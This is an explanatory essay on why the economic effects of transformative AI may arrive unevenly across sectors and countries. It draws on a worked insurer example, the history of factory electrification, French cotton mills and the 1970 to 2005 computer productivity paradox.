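# Why the effects of transformative AI may arrive unevenly across regions and sectors

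## From what AI can do to what it changes

Transformative AI is AI that would affect the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI had not had an effect on that scale by late 2026, although the strongest systems could do work that very few people can do. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how quickly such abilities change the economy, and about why some industries and countries are affected long before others.

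AI's abilities are easiest to see in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers and open since 1859. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct.

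AI has also improved at more ordinary work, above all in software. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with little supervision, and agents are usually measured by their "time horizon". In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a given agent would succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned the same day that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, or two working days. Frontier capability is what the most capable existing systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

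Most of the world's work is still done without generative AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that fewer than one in five working-age people used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code on request) in the first quarter of 2026. Use is higher in the United States. Survey figures for the second quarter of 2026 in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* show that 39.2% of employed adults there had used generative AI for work in the past week, but that it assisted only 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2% of them. The savings figure is rough because workers estimated it themselves, but it would be small even if it were wrong by half.

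The gap between 39.2% and 6.3% reflects the difference between adoption and intensity of use. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and intensity of use is how much of an adopter's work the technology does. Diffusion covers the growth of both.

### The five steps

Between a system's ability and a change in the economy lie five steps.

1. A system can do a task.
2. People can get the system.
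3. They adopt it.
4. They use it intensively and reorganise work around it.
5. The change shows in output, prices and jobs.

Much of the argument about the speed of AI comes from people talking about different steps. A benchmark score is evidence about the first step and a count of users is evidence about the third, but neither settles what is happening at the fifth. Similarly, the diffusion lag, the time between a technology becoming available and its reaching a given level of use or effect, means little unless the level is specified. Half of all firms might have a tool within five years and still take another twenty to get much benefit from it.

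### One insurer, from start to finish

An imaginary insurer of cars and homes has 200 claims handlers, who each work 1,600 hours a year and together settle 200,000 claims a year, an average of 96 minutes per claim. A handler spends 40 of those minutes reading the papers and writing a summary, 16 checking the policy, 20 telephoning customers and repairers, and 20 making the decision and writing the letter. An AI system then becomes available that can write the summary, and a handler needs only ten minutes to check it.

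AI may be less able to do this work at this insurer than a test score suggests. METR warns that its test tasks are self-contained, well specified and scored by a program, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its time horizons also correspond to what a newcomer could do, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, whereas a claims handler with fifteen years at the firm knows which garage pads its invoices. AI's abilities are also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) noted that leading systems answered expert-level science questions yet struggled to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Some of those failings may be gone by now, but an insurer that wants to use AI to assess photographs of a dented door has to test this for itself.

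What AI can do for an insurer can also depend on where the insurer is, because models work better in some languages than in others. Microsoft reported that in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese on a standard test of general knowledge. A year and a half later, GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. AI therefore became capable enough to be useful later for a firm in Osaka than for one in Ohio, although both had access to the same models.

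The second step is getting the system, which price, access and law can delay. The insurer must be able to afford the tool for 200 people. The supplier must serve the country where the insurer operates, and data protection law must allow customers' medical and financial records to pass through the supplier's computers. Many people face a more basic obstacle, because AI needs electricity, an internet connection and a computing device. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counts nearly four billion people who lack the basics needed to use AI.

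Even if the insurer buys licences for everyone, the handlers decide whether to use the software, and their decision depends partly on trust and skill. A wrong summary could lead to a wrongly refused claim, with the handler's name on the letter. Similar caution seems to show up in survey data. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers and found that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI at work, compared with the 61% predicted from their exposure, meaning the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle speed up or do. The paper points to sensitive records, and to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in similar tasks. It also found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. This may be because learning takes time and effort, though keen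 people may also have started earlier.

If 60% of handlers at the invented insurer use the tool on one claim in four, it is used on 15% of all claims. Saving 30 minutes on each of those claims saves an average of four and a half minutes across all claims, or under 5% of the working time. The total can be this low even when the tool works well, as this one does by cutting the time for its intended task by three quarters. In the American survey figures, the share of hours AI saves is similarly much smaller than the share of workers who use it.

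Going further means changing the firm. The policy records sit in a database from the 1990s that the AI system cannot read. By custom, a supervisor signs off every payment, so claims wait days for approval. The firm has to connect the old database, decide which small claims to pay without human review, persuade the regulator that customers can still challenge a refusal, and retrain the handlers for the difficult cases that remain. Economists call this complementary investment, meaning the spending on reorganisation, skills, data and equipment that a new technology needs before it yields a return. It can easily cost more than the software. It also makes the firm's performance look worse for a while, because staff spend time redesigning the claims process instead of settling claims.

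The fourth step is slow for the economy as a whole partly because every industry must take it separately. AI looks like a general-purpose technology, meaning that it can be used in most industries, keeps improving, and leads its users to invent further things. Electricity is the standard example. The AI company supplies the same model to the insurer, a hospital and a shipping line, but what the insurer learns about paying small claims automatically does little to help the hospital run a ward.

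### When the change becomes visible

Economists usually look for the fifth step in productivity, which they measure in two ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to all measured inputs of labour and capital (such as buildings, machines and software). A firm that buys a lot of equipment can raise its labour productivity without raising its TFP much.

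In the insurer's first year with the tool, the claims handlers save nearly 5% of their time, but they work the same hours and settle the same number of claims. They use the saved time to work less hurriedly or write more careful letters. That may be worth having, but it won't show up in statistics of output per hour.

Suppose that after the reorganisation the tool handles every claim and each takes 66 minutes. The same 200,000 claims now need 220,000 hours instead of 320,000, so labour productivity rises by 45%. TFP rises by less, because the firm now pays for more software and computers. At €40 an hour, the old process used €12.8 million of labour and, say, €3.2 million of capital, for a total of €16 million. The new one uses €8.8 million of labour and €5.2 million of capital, for a total of €14 million. Output is unchanged, so TFP is up by about 14%. Both figures are correct, so anyone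 who quotes a productivity gain should say which measure it uses.

Even if the AI system read the papers perfectly and nobody had to check its work, each claim would still need 56 minutes of other work. Labour productivity could therefore rise by at most 71% until the telephoning and deciding also took less time.

Effects on prices and jobs are harder to work out from inside the firm. The premium falls if competitors make the same savings and compete for customers; otherwise the shareholders may keep the money. At 220,000 hours the firm needs about 138 handlers, unless cheaper claims handling lets it sell many more policies. Software development may be an example of that kind of growth in demand. Code uploads to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, rose by 78% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft, which owns the site and sells AI coding tools.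 The number of software developers employed in the United States rose by 8.5% over 2025. Microsoft suggests that cheaper software may be raising demand for it, but adds that it is too early to know. The rise in uploads is a sign of changed work, at the fourth step, and does not measure whether the extra code was useful.

### Uneven in what way?

The five steps happen at different speeds in different sectors and places. Using American survey data, the St. Louis Fed found that around 80% of computer programmers use AI at work, compared with 10.4% of licensed practical and vocational nurses. In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, the World Bank stresses that countries differ sharply in their ability to turn access into productivity. The constraints it lists include weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions. Several of these, such as weak management, limit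 productivity even after people have the technology.

When AI affects a country depends partly on its mix of industries. A country where most people work in farming, construction and care would be affected later than one where most work in offices, even if each of its industries changed as fast as the same industry abroad. National averages hide this effect, and they also hide differences between sectors within each country. AI may well change the work of a bank in Lagos years before it changes that of a plumber in Oslo.

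A more important distinction, which people often skip, is whether AI's effects on two sectors differ in timing or in eventual size. AI could change nursing as thoroughly as it changes programming, but fifteen years later. Or it could take over the paperwork and permanently leave the rest of the job alone. Low use in 2026 is consistent with either outcome. Likewise, none of the truck drivers in the St. Louis Fed's survey reported using generative AI to drive, but we can infer very little from that about how self-driving vehicles will eventually affect the job.

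The reason a figure is low is a better guide to how large AI's effect will eventually be than the figure itself. High prices, missing skills and old databases mostly cause delay, since prices fall, people learn, and firms eventually replace their computers. Patients' preference for human care could limit the effect permanently, whatever the machines can do. Law can do either, since a rule may hold a product back for three years of testing or permanently reserve a decision for a person.

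### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers every step from what AI can do to what it changes. Randomised experiments, which give AI to some people and not others, show whether it helps with a particular task, but they usually leave the organisation around the task as it was. Studies of workplaces and professions can show how work is reorganised, though the places that change early are seldom typical. Usage logs, the records that AI and software companies keep of how and where people use their products, give detailed information about users but none about anyone else. For example, Anthropic compared its own logs with what AI could theoretically do. Language models could speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks and were affecting 33% in practice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*,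 but the usage data came only from Claude, so the comparison leaves out work done with rival products.

Surveys and official statistics cover whole economies, including firms that do nothing with AI, but they arrive late and depend on what respondents remember or accountants record. Cross-country data show where AI is spreading, but it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of wealth and schooling in the places that use it most. Economic models show what would follow if, for example, cheap reading by AI could or could not make up for slow decision-making, but other evidence is needed to determine which assumption is true. Only history offers cases in which a technology has gone through all five steps, which took about forty years for electricity in factories, but these cases involve technologies other than AI.

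## Electrification and the redesign of the factory, 1880 to 1940

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station, the first commercial central power station in the United States, began supplying customers in New York in September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. American manufacturers probably began driving machines with electricity the following year. In 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, as the economic historian Paul David pointed out in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", which compared this delay with the slow returns to computers. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* summarizes his point. The big gains came in the 1920s. They took forty years largely because of how power got from the engine to the machine.

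### Four ways of driving a machine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traced the electrification of factories through the engineering journals of the time. In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafting turned from morning until night even if most of the machines were idle, and when a line shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room. Belts passed between floors through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through the same holes. A large plant might have thousands of feet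 of shafting and thousands of drip oilers, which the machine operators had to fill every day.

The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. In what Devine calls electric line shaft drive, the owner replaced the steam engine with a motor and belted the motor to the same shafts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The purpose of the change was to let the mill draw its power from a dam upriver, and the weaving floors worked as before. This was a sensible way to improve a factory at the time, because it changed only the power source of a system that everyone knew how to run. One shoe factory in Maine still used electric line shaft drive in 1962.

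Group drive replaced the long shafts with short ones, each with its own motor and serving one set of machines. An early General Electric plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. A manager could now shut down one shop while the others ran, or run one shop at night without turning the shafting in the rest of the plant. A broken shaft stopped only the machines it drove. The shafts could also point in different directions. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with its shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with belts from one central shaft. Within each shop, though, the machines still stood in line under a turning shaft.

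Unit drive replaced the shafts with electrical wires and gave each machine its own motor, usually mounted on the machine itself.

Manufacturers could arrange a factory entirely to suit the work only after unit drive gave each machine its own electric motor. Shafts and belts lose power to friction, so a shaft-driven factory worked best when its machines were close to the engine. This favoured multi-storey buildings with a central source of power, strong enough to hold heavy machinery and overhead shafting. Group drive, in which one electric motor ran several machines, reduced the problem of distance, but the building still had to carry shafting and the machines still had to line up beneath it. With unit drive, a machine could stand anywhere a wire could reach. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe the factories that followed as lighter,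 single-storey buildings with machines placed in the order the product needed them, so that materials moved through faster and with less back-tracking.

Removing the overhead belts and shafts also brought gains that few people had planned for. A travelling crane could lift work in and out of machines anywhere in the plant. The U.S. Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Lamps and skylights could go where the shafts had been, and grease-laden dust no longer blew around the room. Machines ran at a steadier speed because belts no longer slipped. A growing firm could add a department without rehanging the shafts in the old ones.

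The energy savings mattered much less. Devine reports that group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a factory's product, so the coal savings lowered total cost by less than 1%. Unit drive saved more energy but usually cost more to install, because it often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity. A motor serving a group could be sized for the average load, since the machines rarely all ran at full load at once, but a motor driving a single machine had to meet that machine's peak load.

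Higher output paid for the extra motors. Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that driving machines with electric motors often raised production by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said that he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times the power of shafts and belts. These were early enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, so their gains were probably larger than the average factory could expect. But they had identified the source of the gains two decades before those gains appeared in national statistics.

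### The surge of the 1920s

The table shows electric motors' share of the power that drove American factory machinery and two measures of productivity, both indexed to 1879 = 100. Devine compiled all the figures.

| Year | Electric motors' share of drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
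| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Until 1919, manufacturers' output per hour of work was rising, but their output per dollar of buildings and machines was falling. Both then rose between 1919 and 1929, when factory output grew by 64%, hours worked fell by 5% and capital grew by 8%. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

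The jump was probably less sudden than those two figures suggest. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, an expanded version of their essay, David and Wright (2003) put TFP growth at 0.2% a year for 1909 to 1919. They suggest that the First World War may have held up investment in redesigned factories, in which case some of the growth of the 1920s was catching up. Averaged over the two decades, TFP grew by about 2.7% a year, still far above the 0.7% a year of 1889 to 1909.

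Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, separated the trend in American labour productivity from the business cycle. They found that trend growth began to speed up around 1906 and had levelled off at a higher rate by the mid-1920s. The lasting increase was about one percentage point a year, which is a big change if it continues for decades but much smaller than a leap from 1% to 5%. On this reading, the benefits arrived gradually as motors spread, and a boom made the last stage look more dramatic.

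The share of factory drive supplied by electric motors also doesn't show how factories used them. It includes motors that turned long line shafts and motors that drove groups of machines, and nobody at the time collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used. When electric motors passed half of all factory drive, around 1919, most of them were probably not yet used for unit drive, the system that mattered most, in which each machine has its own motor. Devine infers from textbooks, technical debates and machine design that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War.

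### Why it took forty years

David and Wright attributed much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound building full of shafts could carry on at little extra cost or pay for a whole new plant. The coal saving was far too small to justify scrapping the old plant, and the larger gains required a different building. Somebody starting from an empty field had to pay for a building and a power system anyway, so electrification was easier to justify. Few manufacturers would write off equipment early, as Devine notes, and utilities had more success with firms that were building new premises. The pace of electrification therefore depended on how fast factories wore out and how much new construction there was. Strong investment in the 1920s increased the number of factories that manufacturers could design around motors.

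Power was also expensive or hard to get. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in American factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. For a big manufacturer, going electric could mean building a private power station, and small manufacturers often couldn't electrify. By 1919, 57% of motor capacity ran on electricity from utilities. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper per unit of output, and alternating current could carry power long distances. David and Wright add a political cause. State regulators largely replaced town governments in overseeing utilities, which made it easier to raise capital for regional networks. The real price of power fell substantially after 1914 to 1917.

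Even when power was cheap, factory owners had to work out how to use it. During the 1890s most engineers advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors, or unit drive, to become standard for nearly all large tools, yet in 1926 an engineer at General Electric still thought it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in a plant. Toolmakers had to learn as well. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook described only a trend towards building the motor into the machine. Some utilities tried to speed up adoption by providing technical help along with electricity. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation work for free.

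The three causes reinforced each other. A toolmaker had little reason to redesign a lathe for factories that had no cheap power, and a factory owner had less reason to buy power while most lathes still came with pulleys. This makes it hard to know how much shorter the delay would have been if, for example, power had been cheap in 1895. Water power near Niagara Falls was cheap from that year, and manufacturers moved there, but they built their new plants around group drive. Cheap power alone would probably have sped up the spread of electric factories more than their redesign.

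### Which sectors gained

Productivity gains in the 1920s varied widely across the American economy. According to David and Wright, TFP rose over the decade by 76% in manufacturing, 41% in mining and 14% in farming, against about 22% for the private economy as a whole. Around 1930 only about 4% of American farms had electric motors. Running wires to scattered farms costs much more per customer than running them to a district of mills, and farmers could not use motors to reorganise a harvest the way manufacturers used them to reorganise an assembly floor. Electricity does not fully explain the ranking, since farmers and miners were also adopting other machines. Homes were also slow to electrify. In 1940, almost six decades after Pearl Street opened, 78.7% of occupied American homes had electric light.

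Within manufacturing, the early users of electric motors were industries that particularly needed cleanliness, steady speed and easy control, such as printing, clothing and textiles. In 1889 printing and publishing alone had more than a quarter of all the electric motor capacity in factories. By the 1920s the gains were widespread, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transport equipment, had already done unusually well in the previous decade. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises everywhere, like yeast, and growth that pops up in odd places, like mushrooms. American manufacturing in the 1920s fit the yeast pattern, as one would expect if a general-purpose technology was behind the growth.

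### Britain, Japan and Germany

If electrification caused the American surge, other countries should have seen something similar when they electrified. Britain started late. It had many small local electricity suppliers, and Parliament did not set up the Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid, until 1926. Most of the grid was built between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright find that British factories then electrified faster than American ones had, and that by the end of the 1930s electric power was about as widespread in British manufacturing as in American. They see this as an advantage of follower countries, which adopt a technology after others have developed it and can avoid the leader's mistakes.

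The British gain was much smaller, however. TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. The pattern was still closely similar to America's. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades, but between 1924 and 1937 it rose in every group of manufacturing industries.

Ristuccia and Solomou dispute that Britain caught up. They estimate that for most of the interwar period an American factory worker used about three times as much electricity as a British or German one. British use per worker reached the American level of 1912 only in 1925, and by 1938 it had reached the American level of the early 1920s. The two findings may be compatible, because British factories could have run as large a share of their machinery on electricity as American ones while having less machinery per worker. Britain would then have caught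 up in adoption but not in electricity used per worker, which probably did more for productivity.

David and Wright also point to schooling to explain the smaller British gain. Redesigned American factories needed workers who could read, calculate and learn one routine after another, and the spread of high schools before the 1920s had produced plenty of them. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and little had replaced them. This explanation is plausible, but Britain also had an overvalued pound and had lost export markets in the 1920s, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate these causes.

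Japan is a better example of a quick follower. Its cotton spinners used electric power by 1903, went through group drive, and adopted unit drive from the 1920s, as Japanese firms began making small motors of six to eight horsepower. David and Wright, citing the economist Ryoshin Minami, report that by 1930 the switch to electric power was more complete in Japan than in the United States, although Japan had borrowed all of the technology. One reason is that Japan had less steam-driven plant to replace. Many small weaving sheds could not afford the high fixed costs of steam engines. Electric motors were the first mechanical power within their means, so they went directly from hand looms to power looms. Small match factories similarly held out against the Swedish Match Trust by putting small motors on German-designed match-making machines.

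The timing of the Japanese productivity gain is uncertain. In Minami's estimates, manufacturing TFP grew by 4.3% a year in the 1920s and 2.2% a year in the decades on either side, a pattern similar to the American surge but milder. Older estimates that David and Wright mention show slower growth in the 1920s than in the surrounding years. Ristuccia and Solomou, who look at labour productivity, find growth of only 0.4% a year from 1916 to 1927 and then 3.1% a year from 1927 to 1938. They also find that Japan in 1929 had about as much electric motor capacity per worker as the United States had in 1918. That lag is roughly consistent with a later productivity surge, but the data are too weak to match growth precisely to the spread of motors.

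Germany is an exception to the link between electrification and faster productivity growth. It used about as much electricity per factory worker as Britain, and labour productivity in its factories grew quickly, by 2.8% a year from 1925 to 1938. But it had already grown by 2.7% a year from 1902 to 1913, so there was no clear acceleration. Ristuccia and Solomou attribute this to the lost war, hyperinflation, the depression and then a regulated economy cut off from trade. They conclude that electrification was possibly necessary for a lasting acceleration and certainly not sufficient. The claim that it was possibly necessary has rather little support, because the comparison covers only four countries and one of them needs a special explanation.

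### Wages, immigration and management

Expensive labour, rather than electrification, might explain why American factories became more productive in the 1920s. More than a million Europeans a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war stopped them, and new laws in the early 1920s kept mass immigration from resuming. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. These changes would have raised output per hour even in a factory that still drove its machines with belts.

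David and Wright accept most of the objection. They argue that the surge came from two largely independent developments that happened to coincide and made each other more valuable. An unreliable worker could easily disrupt an electrified line, so steady employees were worth more. A worker whose machine had its own motor could also use more discretion in running it.

There is reason to think expensive labour was not the only cause of the rise in productivity. If it had been, firms would have replaced workers with machinery, and output per unit of capital would have fallen as output per hour rose. Instead, both rose, and industries with larger gains in one tended to have larger gains in the other. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that electrified more. In British manufacturing, real labour costs rose by about 4.5% a year between 1913 and 1924, almost exactly as in the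 United States, but no comparable burst of productivity followed. Britain also lacked cheap power nationwide in those years, however, so the comparison is just as consistent with the view that both expensive labour and cheap power were needed.

Management may also explain part of the productivity surge. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* draws on the historian Alfred Chandler, who attributed much of the productivity growth after the war to large companies whose salaried managers coordinated the flow of goods from one unit to the next. Over five years in the early 1920s, Ford cut the time from ore at the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electric motors helped inside the plant, but scheduling the ore boats depended on management. Correlations across industries cannot separate the contributions of motors, wages and management to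 the surge, partly because the best-run firms were likely to act on all three at once.

### An earlier redesign: French cotton mills

Cotton spinning offers a cleaner test of whether redesigning the workplace itself caused delay. Before mechanisation, most spinners were women who worked at home and made one thread at a time. The machines that British inventors developed in the 1760s and 1770s could spin many threads at once, but they usually needed water power and close supervision, so the work had to move into mills. Nobody yet knew how to build a good mill, which had to bring power to every floor, withstand the vibration, let in daylight and keep cotton moving continuously from one machine to the next. Owners also had to find a new way to pay workers, since piece rates made little sense once the pace of work depended on the whole line.

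Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied France's adoption of these machines. They used French state surveys of the output and workforce of individual plants, covering 340 mechanised cotton mills in 1806 and 528 around 1840. The surveys did not include home spinners, so every cotton plant in the data had already adopted the new technology, and any growth between the two dates came after adoption. They compared these mills with ironworks and paper mills, which also adopted new techniques in those decades, but those industries had worked in plants for centuries and could fit the new equipment into their existing buildings.

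Revenue per worker, adjusted for prices, rose by 82% in the cotton mills, 68% in metallurgy and 33% in paper. (These are logarithmic growth rates, so 82% means somewhat more than a doubling.) In metallurgy and paper, good and bad plants alike became more productive, but in cotton the best mills improved only modestly while the worst disappeared. In 1806 a cotton mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2.

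Unproductive mills seldom improved; they closed, and more productive ones opened. Only 5% of the cotton mills of 1806 survived until 1840, compared with 12% of paper mills and 38% of ironworks over slightly different periods. In 1806 the younger half of the cotton mills, those no more than about three years old, were 58% more productive than the older half, and adjusting for the type of machinery hardly changed the gap. The newer owners had apparently seen what worked and built accordingly, while the older ones were stuck with their existing buildings. If the main difficulty had been learning to run the machines, the older mills should have been more productive because they had more practice. By 1840, when good designs had become common knowledge, young mills no longer had an advantage.

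Floor plans support this interpretation. Among 58 mills with known dimensions and founding dates, those built before 1820 ranged from long and narrow to perfectly square and had up to seven storeys. Later mills were mostly oblong, with about three storeys. The sample is small and probably leans towards large, successful firms whose records survived, though that bias should understate the variety of early designs. The surveys also cover only two points in time, more than thirty years apart and with the Napoleonic Wars in between. The same pattern appears within regions and after allowing for battles and access to markets. Something else peculiar to cotton may have been forcing weak mills to close, but the floor plans and the advantage of young mills are hard to explain unless building design mattered.

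The French case also shows that followers do not always avoid the difficulties of early adoption. France followed Britain in cotton, as Japan later followed the United States in electricity, but the first French mills still repeated a great deal of trial and error. Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and British mill owners were still experimenting until around 1830, so a French owner in 1806 had no finished design to copy. By contrast, a Japanese spinner in the 1920s could install small motors in an arrangement that American engineers had spent thirty years debating.

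## Computers and the productivity paradox, 1970 to 2005

Economists became interested in how slowly electric motors had raised productivity largely because computers seemed to be following the same course. In July 1987 Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this combination of visible technical progress and weak growth in measured productivity the productivity paradox.

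*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that growth in American output per hour fell from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% after 1973. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell from 1.9% to 0.2%, and most other industrial countries slowed similarly. Few firms had computers when the slowdown began, so computers can hardly have caused it. The puzzle was why the slowdown continued as computers spread. By mid-1987 about one American worker in four used a computer, according to a count published in The New York Review of Books.

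Economists offered four main explanations for the paradox. Computers might still have been too small a share of the economy's capital to matter, or they might have raised output in ways that statisticians missed. Firms might have needed time to reorganise around computers, or computers might have been less useful than people thought. Productivity growth then picked up, which makes it possible to test all four explanations.

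### The acceleration and its end

In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year over the next decade. Four years later its forecast was 2.7%. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007) calculated in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* that actual growth was 1.49% a year from 1973 to 1995, 2.70% from 1995 to 2000 and 3.09% from 2000 to 2005. The government first reported growth of 0.8% for 1996, raised the figure to 1.9% a year later, and by 2007 put it at 2.7%. The statistics available in early 1997 therefore showed no sign that the paradox was easing, although the surge had already begun.

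In *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001), the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, traced nearly all of the initial jump to six sectors: retailing, wholesaling, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. In the other 70% of the economy, small gains and losses cancelled out. Solow chaired the study's advisory committee.

Chip makers had the most striking productivity growth, which rose from 43% to 66% a year because Intel, under pressure from its rival AMD, released faster chips more often and statisticians count a faster chip as more output.

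Retailing mattered because it employs so many people. In 1987 Wal-Mart had 9% of the American market for general merchandise and was 40% more productive than its competitors. By the mid-1990s it had 27% of the market and was 48% more productive. Competitors then copied its huge stores, warehouse logistics, electronic ordering and wireless barcode scanners, and raised their productivity by 28% between 1995 and 1999. Online shopping contributed almost nothing to these gains, since it made up only 0.9% of retail sales in 2000. Drug wholesalers similarly automated their warehouses with barcodes, scanners and picking machines, mostly using technology available before 1995.

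Some of these gains would not last. McKinsey attributed almost half of the jump in general merchandise retailing to shoppers who felt richer and bought more expensive goods. In securities, online trading let the same number of front-line staff handle ten times as many trades, but half of the sector's jump came from the soaring stock market.

In *Explaining a Productive Decade*, Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) found a somewhat broader revival. Productivity growth rose after 1995 in eight of fifteen sectors, which together made up 73% of the private economy. After 2000 it slowed in durable goods, wholesaling, retailing and finance, though the two trade sectors still did well, and it sped up in construction, utilities, information and non-durable goods. Industries whose profits had fallen furthest by 2001 tended to make the largest productivity gains in the following years. This looks like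 cost cutting, which a firm can't repeat indefinitely.

Productivity growth had slowed considerably by 2007. Oliner and colleagues expected about 2.25% a year from then on, with a plausible range of 1.25% to 3.25%, and Jorgenson and colleagues expected about 2.5%. Over the following decade, growth was roughly half its 1995 to 2005 rate, near the bottom of Oliner's range and close to its pace before 1995.

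### Too few computers to matter

Economists estimate how much a type of equipment adds to growth by multiplying the growth rate of its stock by its share of total income. In the first half of the 1990s, the stock of computer hardware in American business grew by about 17% a year, but hardware earned only 1.4% of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Oliner and Sichel had made this argument in 1994 and concluded that there was no puzzle because expectations had been unrealistic. Jorgenson and Stiroh reached a similar view a year later, with a lower estimate of 0.15 points. Allowing for unusually high returns on computers would not have changed the result much, because their share was too small.

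Computers then became a bigger part of the economy. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel repeated their calculation and found that hardware added about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth between 1996 and 1999, or 1.1 points with software and communications equipment included. Labour productivity growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed almost half a point of that rise to wider use of information technology and another quarter of a point to better ways of making computers and the chips inside them. Their estimate of the effect was small when computers were scarce and grew as computers spread, which supports this explanation.

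The method has a serious weakness, though. It assumes that every kind of capital earns the same return after costs. Personal computers lose value quickly, so they must earn a lot to match the return on other capital. Oliner and Sichel put the required return for 1997 at 68% of the computer's value, made up of 4% net return, about 30% for depreciation and 34% for falling prices. The calculation would assign this return even to computers that a firm bought and never used. Other assumptions lead to very different estimates. Michael Kiley, a colleague of theirs at the Federal Reserve, assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work, and estimated that hardware had reduced growth since the mid-1970s. Karl Whelan, another colleague, assumed that old computers stay fully productive until they are scrapped, and estimated that hardware had added more than 0.8 percentage points a year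 to growth in 1996 to 1998.

### Output that nobody counted

The economist Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994 that more than 70% of private investment in computers went into trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services. The output of a bank or an insurer is hard to define, let alone measure. For example, a withdrawal from a cash machine cost a bank about half as much as one from a teller, but customers withdrew smaller amounts about twice as often, so the bank saved little. Banking statistics left out the convenience customers gained.

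Triplett thought that errors of this kind probably hid some of the benefit of computers, but not enough to resolve the paradox. Productivity growth had dropped abruptly around 1973. Bad measurement could explain the drop only if the statistics had suddenly become much worse, or if badly measured industries had suddenly become much larger, and neither had happened. Economists had also devised better measures of banking output, which did not show faster growth.

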